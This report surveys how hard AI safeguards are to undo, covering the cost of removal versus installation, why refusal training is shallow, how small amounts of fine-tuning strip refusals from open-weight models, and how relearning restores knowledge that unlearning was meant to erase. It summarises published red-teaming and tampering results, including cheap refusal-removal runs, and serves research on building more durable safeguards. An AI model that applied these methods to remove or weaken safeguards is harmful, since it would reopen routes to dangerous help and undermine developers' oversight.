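# Which AI safety measures are hard to reverse and which are easily undone

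## What it means to undo a safeguard, and how the cost is measured

Developers and governments use many kinds of safeguards for artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A developer can train a chatbot to decline requests for help with a weapon, keep documents on dangerous biology out of its training data, or screen its answers with a filter. Chip makers can build limits into AI chips, and governments can require a licence to export the chips. These measures differ in how well they work and how hard they are to remove.

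Undoing a safeguard means changing the system so that the safeguard no longer works for any later request. A jailbreak, in which a user finds a clever wording that gets one forbidden answer, bypasses the safeguard but leaves it in place for the next user.

### How a language model is made, and who holds it

Most of these safeguards apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A model's weights, billions of numbers set during training, determine how it turns a user's text into a reply. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text from billions or trillions of examples and acquires most of its knowledge. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs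 hundreds of millions of dollars.

Post-training is all the training after pretraining that shapes how the model behaves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate the model's answers and the developer trains it towards the kind they preferred. Fine-tuning means further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of data, and it costs little compared with pretraining. Developers install many of their safeguards by fine-tuning, and other people can remove them the same way.

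Whether someone can undo a safeguard depends largely on who has the weights. Anybody can download, run and change an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and offers access only through a service, as Anthropic did with Claude 4. As a middle course, OpenAI has let customers fine-tune GPT-5 through its service without handing over the weights. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that fine-tuning can strip safeguards from closed models as well. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so an ability that only a closed model has today may well appear in a downloadable one before long.

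### Installation cost, removal cost and their ratio

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines tampering as modifying a model's weights or its internal representations, the patterns of activity inside it as it runs. Qi and colleagues call a safeguard durable if nobody can remove it by modifying the weights, or if doing so is "significantly harder", which needs to be quantified.

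Installation cost, I, is the total cost of putting a safeguard in place, including any useful ability the model loses. Removal cost, R, is the total cost to a given party of undoing the safeguard while keeping the system useful. A ratio R/I well above 1 favors the defender, because removal costs more than installation, and a ratio well below 1 favors whoever wants to remove the safeguard.

The ratio and the size of R can point in different directions. Take an invented case in which a developer has a choice:

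| | Installation cost I | Removal cost R | R/I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light safeguard | $1,000 | $20,000 | 20 |
| Heavy safeguard | $5,000,000 | $500,000 | 0.1 |

A group with $50,000 to spend will get through the light safeguard but not the heavy one, even though the light safeguard has a much better ratio. Whether a group gets through depends on how R compares with what that group could or would pay. The ratio affects how long the defender can keep going. At 0.1, a developer who reinstalls the safeguard in every new model spends ten dollars for each dollar its opponents spend on removing it, which may still be worth paying if the safeguard prevents a large harm.

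Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that the realistic aim is to make removing them onerous. On that view, R is always finite for someone who has the weights. R also has a ceiling, because nobody would pay more to remove a safeguard than to train an equivalent model without it.

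### Who does the undoing

R is always a cost to somebody, and it can be close to zero for one party and prohibitive for another.

If the developer of an open-weight model supplies a separate filter for harmful answers, a user who has the weights can run the model without the filter, which is why Casper and colleagues describe such filters as trivial to disable. When the same filter is placed in front of a closed model, the user cannot disable it without breaking into the developer's computers.

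The developer of the closed model can switch that filter off by changing a setting. It can often undo trained safeguards too, by going back to an earlier version of the model that it still has in storage. But a developer that removed dangerous documents before pretraining has no earlier version trained on them, so it would have to retrain or fine-tune like anyone else, though with more money and better data.

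A chip's owner can open it up, unlike a customer who rents it over the internet. This difference matters for what Casper and colleagues call hardware locking, which ties a model to particular secured chips. An attacker needs more than a copy of the weights to get around a working lock.

A government needs no technical skill to undo its own rule. It can repeal a licence requirement or stop enforcing it, though this takes time and political bargaining. A company subject to the rule can obey it, lobby to change it, challenge it in court or break it. Governments can also order companies on their territory to add or drop a safeguard, so a safeguard that no user can remove may still be removed by government order.

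Some people undo safeguards without meaning to. Hossain and colleagues distinguish malicious tampering from the accidental kind, in which a company fine-tunes a model for ordinary business and weakens its refusals as a side effect. Removing the safeguard then takes no effort or expense beyond the fine-tuning itself.

### What goes into the removal cost

Researchers most often report computing time, which can be small. Casper and colleagues note that even when a safeguard resists thousands of fine-tuning steps (each one an update of the weights), the whole attempt may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

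Someone removing a safeguard also needs suitable data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text from which they had filtered out certain biology content. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge using a collection of biology texts available only to people who register. Casper and colleagues say it is an open question whether gathering such data would slow a determined group.

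R also includes the skill needed to remove a safeguard. Bengio and colleagues expect that many users lack the skill or the incentive, but worry about the few who are highly motivated. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* treats skill as a fragile barrier, because AI agents are getting better at the engineering that removal requires. If so, this part of R shrinks as the agents improve, even if the safeguard stays the same.

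R should also include lost ability, because tampering can damage the model. Hossain and colleagues count an attempt as successful only if the model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test falls by no more than 10 per cent. Without such a limit, a tester can end up with a model that agrees to every harmful request but is too damaged to help with any of them. The limit is a judgement call, and when they relaxed it to 20 per cent, the measured harmfulness of the altered models rose further.

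Legal risk varies most with who is removing the safeguard. A company with customers may worry more about licence terms and lawsuits than about paying for chips. Bengio and colleagues observe that people who stole a model's weights would not face the legal, commercial and reputational constraints that hold legitimate developers back.

### Costs paid once and costs paid for every copy

A removed safeguard often stays removed for people who did none of the work. If F is the cost paid once and v the cost paid again for each copy or device, then removal across n copies costs

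R(n) = F + n × v.

For safeguards inside an open-weight model, nearly all of the cost is F. Once one person has done the training and uploaded the altered weights, v for everyone else is just the cost of downloading them. Security engineers had the same problem with copy-protected software and discs, and call it "break once, run everywhere". Websites that host models can raise v somewhat by removing altered versions. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier for casual users but a weak one for motivated users, who can find a copy elsewhere.

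A lock inside a chip can have the opposite cost profile. Suppose opening one chip takes $500 of laboratory work and doesn't make the next one easier to open. Opening a thousand chips then costs $500,000. This holds only as long as each chip has to be opened separately. If somebody finds a design flaw that a program can exploit on every chip of that type, most of the expense moves from the per-chip cost v to the one-time cost F, and the method of removing the lock can be copied as easily as software.

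The components of R divide the same way. Data, know-how and the search for an approach that works all go into F. Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials for each combination of model and type of tampering. The first person to remove a safeguard would have to run the failed trials as well, but later users would not. Each person who runs the altered model takes on legal risk, and every copy carries any damage to the model's abilities.

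### Why steps, tokens and dollars are not interchangeable

Researchers usually state tamper resistance as the number of fine-tuning steps that a safeguard withstands. Others count tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a short word, or hours of chip time. These units do not convert at any fixed rate. The longest removal test in *Deep Ignorance* shows how far apart they can be when set against the training of the model itself:

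| Unit | Removal test | Full training run | Test as a share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 10,000 | 131,130 | about 1/13 |
| Tokens | 305 million | 550 billion | about 1/1,800 |
| Chip-hours | about 34 | about 15,632 | about 1/460 |

The removal test ran for a sizeable fraction of the number of steps in the original training, but it used very few tokens by comparison. O'Brien and colleagues used 4,194,304 tokens for each step of pretraining and at most 32,768 (16 passages of 2,048 tokens) for each step of the test. The chip-hours are only roughly comparable, since the test ran on a newer type of chip.

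Comparisons between studies have the same problem. Among the earlier tests that O'Brien and colleagues list, Łucki and colleagues used up to 3,000 steps with one example per step, while Muhamed and colleagues used no more than 398 steps but up to 32 examples per step. The Łucki test was far longer in steps, but may not have been in the amount of text.

Estimates of what it takes to install a safeguard also depend on the unit. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their filter used 0.83 per cent of the arithmetic operations that went into training. But the filtering run occupied 80 chips for about a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours, which is 18 per cent of the chip time for training. A removal test using 34 chip-hours did not defeat the filter, so the ratio R/I for that kind of attempt is at least 34/2,880, or about 0.01. If the filter's share of chip time had matched its share of operations,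 the figure would be about 0.26. Neither ratio includes salaries.

Dollars give a common unit for the cost of removing a safeguard, but a dollar figure depends on the size of the model and needs a date, because prices fall. To estimate the cost, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* multiplies the number of steps by the cost per step, which gives about $200 for the *Deep Ignorance* test. A step costs more on a larger model, and the post reports no published measurement of how the number of steps changes with size. The post assumes that hardware performance per dollar improves by a factor of 1.4 a year, or 4.2 once better algorithms are included. After three years, a $200 removal would cost about $73 at the slower rate and less than $3 at the faster one. The faster rate is based on gains in training models from scratch, which may not carry over to a short fine-tuning run,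 so it is best treated as an upper limit on how fast the cost falls.

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, propose a measure that is not a cost at all. At regular points during fine-tuning they multiply the model's safety S (the share of hazardous-biology questions it gets wrong) by its general ability C, and add up the products over the whole run of T steps:

tamper resistance integral = ∫₀ᵀ S(t) × C(t) dt.

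A model that stays safe for 400 steps before failing thus scores higher than one that fails at step 50, even if both end in the same state. A model that looks safe because it has lost its abilities scores low. The score is useful for ranking models that took the same test, but a developer can't use it to estimate the resources needed to remove a safeguard.

### What a failed attempt proves

If a tester removes a safeguard for $200, then R is at most $200 for anyone with the same means. A failed attempt supports much less. There are many ways to tamper with a model, and a sensible remover picks the cheapest, so R is the minimum over all of them:

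R = min(R₁, R₂, R₃, …).

If someone spends $200 on one method of undoing a safeguard and fails, this shows that the method costs more than $200, but another method might cost $5. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a study of three open-weight models, showed in experiments that safeguards built to resist fine-tuning remained brittle under cheaper kinds of tampering that involve no training.

Even for a single method, the bound can be unreliable. Qi and colleagues repeated a published test of one defence with the original code, data and settings, changing only the order of the training examples, which they shuffled at random in each of five runs. That alone could make the defence fail. The original test had involved no randomness, so its designers had seen only one of many possible outcomes. Casper and colleagues find a similar gap across the field. Designers often report that their defences resist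 thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but the best results confirmed by outside testers are around several hundred steps, at least for safeguards added after pretraining.

Qi and colleagues hold up the security ratings of household safes as a model for stating such claims more carefully. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't cover longer attacks or other tools. A similar rating for an AI safeguard would have to specify the kind of tampering, the attacker's budget and skill, and the test score at which the safeguard would count as broken.

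## Refusal training

Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. When a chatbot declines to explain how to build a weapon, it is usually because of this training. Developers of both closed and open-weight models use it, but it matters more for open-weight models, because the trained refusals are part of the weights people download, while the developer's filters and account bans are not.

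### How a developer installs refusals

Developers commonly begin with example answers. People, or another AI model, write refusals to a set of harmful requests, and the developer fine-tunes the model to reproduce them. For a request x and a refusal made up of the tokens r₁, r₂ and so on, this supervised fine-tuning lowers the loss

L = −Σₜ log p(rₜ₊₁ | x, r₁ … rₜ),

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. The loss would be zero if the model were certain of every word of the refusal. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) names two drawbacks: somebody has to annotate the data, and the result depends on what the examples happen to cover.

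In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge answers instead of writing them. In the standard version that *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes, the developer uses people's comparisons between pairs of answers to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how well people will like an answer. The developer then updates the chatbot's weights to raise its answers' predicted scores, while limiting how far the chatbot drifts from its starting point. If raters prefer refusals over harmful answers, the chatbot learns to refuse harmful requests.

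Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. With r as the preferred refusal, h as the harmful answer and p₀ as the model before training, the loss for one pair is

L = −log σ( β [ log p(r|x)/p₀(r|x) − log p(h|x)/p₀(h|x) ] ).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how much a given change counts. Before training, p equals p₀, so the bracket is zero and the loss is about 0.69. If training makes the refusal ten times as likely and the harmful answer a tenth as likely, the loss falls to about 0.49 with β at 0.1.

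An AI model can also do much of the rating. In constitutional AI, people write principles, and a model uses them to criticise or compare answers. *EvalSafetyGap* points out that this saves some annotation but still involves human choices.

### What installation costs

Large developers do not seem to publish what refusal training alone costs them, but academic work gives a rough idea of the cost of adding more to a model that already has it. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already had refusal training but still gave harmful answers to 6.2 per cent of the requests in a safety test. Further fine-tuning on 256 refusals reduced that rate to zero, as did fine-tuning on about 10,000. The team ran its experiments on a single chip, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the refusals for the larger set, so nobody had to pay human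 writers.

The top-up also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Llama's score fell from 68.6 to 66.5 with the small set and to 63.1 with the large one. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B lost less than one point with either set.

A commercial developer would spend far more, because it would have to pay for raters, a reward model and repeated rounds of testing. Meta had already paid for all the refusals that Guo and colleagues started from.

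### Why refusals sit near the surface

Refusal training leaves the model's knowledge of harmful subjects in place. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes this training as lowering the probability that the model displays a harmful ability, without eliminating the ability.

Early evidence for this came from very small models. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested whether fine-tuning deletes an old ability or hides it. They trained a model to count how often certain letters occur in a string, then fine-tuned it to count only the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so the model could keep counting the a's and add one, which is roughly what it learned to do. They call a simple adjustment like this, applied to the output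 of an old ability, a wrapper. In several of these models, disabling between 5 and 15 neurons restored the old behaviour.

They then tried models that write simple children's stories. Some had learned to write plot twists in pretraining, and the team fine-tuned them to stop. A control model had never seen a twist in pretraining. One of the fine-tuned models and the control both began with twists in 12 per cent of their stories, and the team trained both to write twists:

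| Training steps | Ability hidden by fine-tuning | Ability never learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The model with the hidden ability got further in 30 steps than the control did in 300, so in this comparison, recovering the ability from behind the wrapper took less than a tenth of the steps needed to learn it. However, a plot twist is very different from weapons knowledge, and other models in the experiment gave noisier results.

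Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training had mostly changed how Llama and Google's Gemma begin an answer. They took harmful answers to 330 harmful requests and compared, at each token, the probabilities from the safety-trained model with those from its base model, which had no safety training. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they separate. For both models, the divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

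Changing the first few words of an answer can greatly reduce the chance that it is harmful. Llama-2-7B-Chat started 96.1 per cent of its answers to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Starting the base model's answers with a refusal cut its share of harmful answers from 68.6 per cent to between 2.1 and 16.4 per cent, depending on the wording. The base model had no safety training, but it had already learned from ordinary text that a refusal tends to continue as a refusal. Safety training can therefore get most of the reward by changing only the opening words, and the rest of the answer has little protection of its own.

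In the same study, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples quickly undid its shallow refusal training. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5 per cent to 22.4 per cent after two updates, 76.4 per cent after four and 87.9 per cent after six.

Later work has mostly tried to explain the pattern. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, start from the fact that training changes a model most where its predictions are poor. Once a refusal is under way, the base model predicts the rest well, so the later tokens have little left to teach. If the model gives each later token a probability above 1 − ε, they prove that the training signal there stays below

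C × √(2ε),

where C caps how strongly the weights can affect the model's raw scores. At ε = 0.02 the limit is a fifth of C. The probabilities they measured were closer to 0.5, however, and at that level the limit equals C and rules out nothing. The proof makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't account for its size in real models. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers a different reason. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights behind them receive training signals from many parts of the answer, whereas a late token contributes only its own.

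A model with shallow refusals can still have a deeper internal trace of what is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal activity, read at the markers that normally open its turn, separates harmful from harmless text more clearly as a harmful answer gets longer. Guo and colleagues found something similar in models that had lost their refusals. The internal signal for refusing still rose from layer to layer, but the signal for complying rose earlier and ended higher. Copying the last layer's activity from the intact model into the damaged one restored 96.9 per cent of the lost preference for refusing. On their account, refusal training connects knowledge from pretraining to a particular reply, and this connection breaks when a model loses its refusals.

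Developers can train refusals to go deeper, as Qi and colleagues did by adding examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares staged training with standard DPO and reports about three times as much total suppression of unsafe tokens. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, and moves most of the change into text where the model assesses the request before deciding. These gains mainly help against users who try to steer an answer past its opening. Whether deeper refusals are also harder to train away is a separate question that tests such as TamperBench can address.

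### How much ability the refusals were holding back

If refusals hide an ability without deleting it, the damage from losing them depends on how strong that ability is. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, tried to measure this in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*. They tested Llama-3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion, before and after removing their refusals. In the main test, they removed refusals by fine-tuning each model on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers.

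They estimated what they call effective dangerous capability by multiplying two scores:

effective dangerous capability = knowledge × compliance.

Knowledge is the share of correct answers on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice proxy benchmark whose questions are themselves harmless. Compliance is the share of 283 openly dangerous biology requests that the model answers, as judged by an AI grader. A model that knows a lot but always refuses scores zero, and so does one that agrees to everything and knows nothing. The safety gap is the difference between the product after removal and the product before. The Llama results, with the products worked out from the published scores, were:

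| Llama-3 model | Knowledge after removal | Compliance before | Compliance after | Product before | Product after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 3B | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| 8B | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| 70B (version 3.3) | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| 405B | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.68 |

Removing refusal barely changed the models' knowledge, which fits the wrapper account. The gap between the intact and altered models roughly doubled from the smallest model to the largest, from 0.32 to 0.65. It dipped at 70B because the intact 70B model already complied with 18 per cent of the requests. Testing only the intact models would have made the 405B model look about as safe as the 1B model.

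The Qwen results support this conclusion less strongly. The two smallest Qwen models complied with about three-quarters of the dangerous requests before removal, so there was little refusal to remove. The gap widened with size largely because the larger original models refused more often. After removal, the product was nearly the same at 7B (0.74) and 72B (0.77).

Removing refusals took very little training at any model size. The Llama models needed between 8 and 24 updates, with 10 for the 1B model and 20 for the 405B. Each update takes more computation on a larger model, but the number of updates rose far more slowly than the number of weights. Fine-tuning lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions from 0.80 to 0.58 in the 1B model, but only from 0.97 to 0.92 in the 405B. A second type of tampering, which involves no training, left quality almost unchanged on the models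 where it worked. A commentary by Adam Hadley in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, cites a case in which someone cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-weight model to about 1 per cent for less than $200.

Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that nobody checked whether the answers to the dangerous requests were correct. They assume that a model does as well on harmful biology questions as on harmless ones, and if it does worse, the product is too high. Guessing alone would also earn 0.25 on a four-choice test, which inflates the small models' figures most. The models had only ordinary safeguards, so the results don't carry over to models that a developer has trained to resist tampering.

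### Losing refusals by accident

To measure accidental loss of refusals, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned models on 100 harmless examples from general instruction-following data. Full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, raised Llama's rate of harmful answers from 6.2 to 75.4 per cent. The rate rose from zero to 85.7 per cent in the version trained on 256 extra refusals, and from zero to 59.6 per cent in the one trained on 10,000. Training on many more refusals gave some protection, but not a lot.

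Training on the 10,000 refusals took about 2,500 updates, and about 25 updates on harmless data undid most of the effect, based on counts calculated from the training settings. Removing the refusals therefore took about 1% as many updates as training them in, though each of the 25 updates was larger.

Some of this loss came with damage to the model's general ability. Llama's MMLU score dropped by a fifth, from 68.6 to 55.0, which would exceed the 10 per cent limit that Hossain and colleagues set for a successful removal. Qwen suffered less general damage, with its MMLU score falling only from 74.3 to 69.7 while its harmful answers rose from 7.3 to 63.6 per cent.

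The fine-tuning method also matters. Many companies use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. With LoRA and 100 examples, Llama's rate of harmful answers fell to 2.4 per cent, but with 5,000 examples it reached 44.8 per cent. Dombrowski and colleagues also used LoRA, and just 50 examples raised the same Llama model's compliance with dangerous biology requests from 0 to 74 per cent. Their examples contained only safe answers, many of them explicit refusals. The two teams used different data, settings and test questions, so it is hard to say which difference mattered, but a company could not count on LoRA to preserve refusals.

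Why harmless data should do this is still under debate. One explanation blames a few unusual examples whose updates happen to work against refusal. Guo and colleagues tested it by choosing the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety training, and more than half of the answers still became harmful. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, give a geometric account. Refusals depend on a few directions in the space of all possible weights, and harmless training begins by moving almost at right angles to them. The path then curves. Under their assumptions, the drift along the sensitive directions grows with the square of training time t, and the loss of alignment with the square of the drift, so that

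loss of alignment ∝ λγ²t⁴,

where λ is the steepness of the sensitive directions and γ the strength of the curving. Doubling the training time multiplies the loss by sixteen. This describes only the early part of training. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples left Llama slightly less harmful than fine-tuning on 100, so the early growth had stopped by then.

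Refusals lost by accident are at least easy to restore. Ten safety examples brought harmful answers back to zero in models fine-tuned on 100 examples, and 50 were enough for models fine-tuned on 5,000. Scores on general tests mostly held steady, which suggests the models weren't simply declining everything. A company can therefore restore refusals with little extra training, but only if it checks its model after fine-tuning and notices the loss.

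### Altered copies, and where refusals still hold

In May 2026 the Financial Times article *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* reported that people had produced thousands of versions of open models without their original controls. Two months later, CTC Sentinel wrote that such versions circulate as freely as the originals, which nobody can recall once they are public.

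Akerman, a law firm that advised companies on the Financial Times investigation, notes that refusal training holds up better in closed models, because users cannot alter it. The developer can also retrain the model when refusals fail, and add hosted filters as a backup. Fine-tuning services are the exception. Hadley cites a commercial model that lost its safety behaviour after fine-tuning on ten examples, which cost a few dollars. Qi and colleagues propose a form of fine-tuning that keeps the probabilities of an answer's first few tokens close to their original values, which reduced the damage from harmful data. This limit only helps when the developer runs the training, because someone with the weights can leave it out.

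Refusals also stop a good deal of casual misuse. Hadley's organisation, Tech Against Terrorism, graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. The testers asked each question only once, much as a casual user might. The models fully refused 57 per cent of the requests, and about 80 per cent of those about explosives. Two of the 27 were altered versions without safety training, and they complied with 89 and 100 per cent of the requests. This suggests that refusal training prevented many harmful answers in the other models. It was still far from reliable, as compliance ranged from 17 to 42 per cent when only the stated reason for a request changed.

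For open models this protection depends on people using the original version.

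## Unlearning: editing knowledge out of a trained model

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights, and anyone who trains the refusals away can use it. Unlearning targets the knowledge itself by editing a finished model until it no longer shows what it learned about a chosen subject. The idea began with privacy, because people in the European Union can ask a company to erase their personal data, and no company could afford to retrain a large model after every request. Safety researchers later applied the same methods to knowledge about weapons and hacking.

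Ideally, the edited model would behave like one that the developer had retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), divides the methods into those intended to remove the knowledge from the weights and those intended only to stop the model from showing it. This difference greatly affects how hard unlearning is to undo. If the knowledge is still there, someone with the weights only has to restore access to it, but if it is gone, they have to teach it to the model again.

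### Three ways to make a model forget

Nearly all methods use two collections of text. The forget set covers what the model should lose, and the retain set represents what it should keep.

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards. Training normally raises the probability p that the model gives to a piece of text, and gradient ascent lowers it for a passage f from the forget set. A retain term does the opposite for a passage r from the retain set, with λ setting its weight. The developer adjusts the weights to minimise

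L = log p(f) − λ log p(r).

The retain term is essential. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), Singh, Müller and colleagues tried to make Meta's Llama-3.2-3B forget 100 facts about five historical events. Gradient ascent alone erased all 100, but the model could no longer answer any questions about related events, and its score on the MMLU exam fell from 59.6 to 23.4, which is no better than guessing. With a retain term, the model still answered 2 per cent of the questions about the facts it was meant to forget, and it scored 57.5 on MMLU.

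Another problem is that log p(f) has no lower limit, so the training never finishes. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) used gradient ascent with a retain term to remove Korean from a small bilingual model. The model's average prediction loss on Korean text rose from 3.5 to 35. With another method, which trains the model to spread its guesses evenly over all tokens, the loss stopped at 12.4, so gradient ascent had made the model much worse at predicting Korean than uniform guessing would be.

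Negative preference optimisation (NPO) slows this runaway. It adapts the DPO loss used in refusal training, but keeps only the rejected answer. With p₀ as the original model's probability, the forget loss is

L = −(2/β) log σ( −β log [ p(f)/p₀(f) ] ).

At the start p equals p₀, and NPO pushes as hard as gradient ascent. The push weakens as the passage becomes less likely. With β at 0.1, it falls to two-thirds of its starting strength when the passage is a thousand times less likely than at the start, and to 2 per cent when it is 10²⁰ times less likely. A long passage can reach that point quickly because its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

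Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works inside the model. As a model reads, each layer turns the text into a long list of numbers, h. RMU picks a random direction u and trains the model so that forget text produces a large signal c in that direction, while retain text produces the same numbers h₀ as before:

L = ‖h(f) − c·u‖² + α ‖h(r) − h₀(r)‖².

*Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes RMU's effect as flooding the model with noise that obscures its access to the knowledge. When a close variant was applied to a 7-billion-weight model, the model's score on hazardous-knowledge questions fell from 54.4 to 25.6 per cent, about the level of guessing. When the random direction was replaced with one associated with truthful answers, that score fell nearly as far, and the model's score on one test of truthfulness rose from 39.0 to 44.9. RMU therefore seems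 to add a signal on top of the knowledge, and the choice of signal can change the model's behaviour on other tasks.

Some unlearning methods leave the original weights unchanged by design. In *BLADE*, Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) train only a small LoRA addition, amounting to about 0.2 per cent of the weights in a 7-billion-weight model. They count it as an advantage that switching off the addition restores the original model. A developer may well want this, for instance to correct a mistaken deletion, but it also lets anyone who holds the two parts separately undo the unlearning with almost no effort.

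### How relearning tests work

A model that fails every question about a subject may still hold the answers. The usual check is a relearning test, in which the tester trains the unlearned model further to see whether the knowledge returns. In the simplest version, the tester trains it on the forgotten material and counts the steps until it regains its old score. A quick recovery suggests that the knowledge was still there, but it is hard to say how quick the recovery must be, because the same training could also teach the facts to a model that had lost them.

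Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to test whether unlearning erases facts or only hides them. They collected facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the year the World Health Organization was founded and the year of an unrelated battle. After making a model unlearn all of them, they retrained it on one part, T, and tested it on the rest, V. If training on T brings back answers in V, those answers must still have been in the weights, so the unlearning had only hidden them.

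They tested the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 on three sets of facts from pretraining: dates of 20th-century events, MMLU questions, and hazardous-knowledge questions with near-duplicates removed. Each set had five parts of 157 questions. The unlearning methods were gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and training on wrong answers. After unlearning, they retrained the model on four parts (628 questions) for up to six passes and tested it on the fifth. To keep the comparison fair, they counted only unlearned models that had lost no more than 5 per cent of their accuracy on the retain set.

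Their measure was

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining.

For every method and all three sets, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent. Guessing inflates the figure somewhat, since a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-choice questions right. But a model with nothing left to recover would have scored far lower. Even when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retain set had dropped to 25 per cent, retraining brought back most of the forgotten dates.

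The exception was a set of invented birthdays, which the model had learned by fine-tuning shortly before the test. The recovery rate for these was below 35 per cent for gradient ascent and for wrong answers, but still high for RMU. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2 per cent after the same retraining, so 35 per cent is close to knowing nothing. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning is easier to reverse because it changes a model only superficially. Unlearning studies often use invented facts because they are easy to control, and this result suggests that unlearning methods seem more effective in such studies than they are.

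Knowledge could in principle escape the test if a model hid each fact separately, because retraining on some facts might not release the others. Deeb and Roger tried to build such a case by making a model forget some birthdays and keep others of the same kind. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35 per cent while accuracy on the others stayed at 82. Retraining brought the forgotten ones back to 83, which shows that the knowledge was still there. This is reassuring about the test, but they acknowledge that facts hidden in different layers might stay hidden, so low recovery does not prove that the knowledge is gone.

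### Why the knowledge comes back so easily

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, trace the problem to the directions in which unlearning moves a model's internal activity. They recorded this activity while Llama-3.1-8B read the forget set, then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activity varies and ranks them by how much it varies along each. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, with very little in each of the many minor ones.

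Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and relearning mostly restored them, often by more than 90 per cent. The minor components changed little during unlearning, but what change there was tended to survive. Xiao and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of training, in which a component with variance σ² recovers over T relearning steps by roughly

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T),

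where c is a constant. Suppose a dominant component has recovered by 90 per cent after some number of steps. A component with a hundredth of its variance will have recovered by only 2.3 per cent, and would need a hundred times as many steps to reach 90. Dominant components carry patterns that many passages share, so almost any text on the subject pushes them back into place.

If this is right, a developer should put the changes into the minor components. The team's method, minor component unlearning (MCU), subtracts the average activity and the strongest components before it calculates the forget loss, so the training signal acts on what is left. MCU can be added to other methods. In the table below, the base method is MLP Breaking, which trains parts of each layer to give outputs unrelated to their old ones. CIR, an earlier technique by other researchers, strips dominant components from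 the weight updates themselves. Each cell gives accuracy on held-out questions before and after relearning, and guessing would score about 25.

| Method | Hacking | Biology | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
| with MCU | 26.0 → 52.0 | 29.1 → 57.5 | 29.0 → 49.5 |
| with CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
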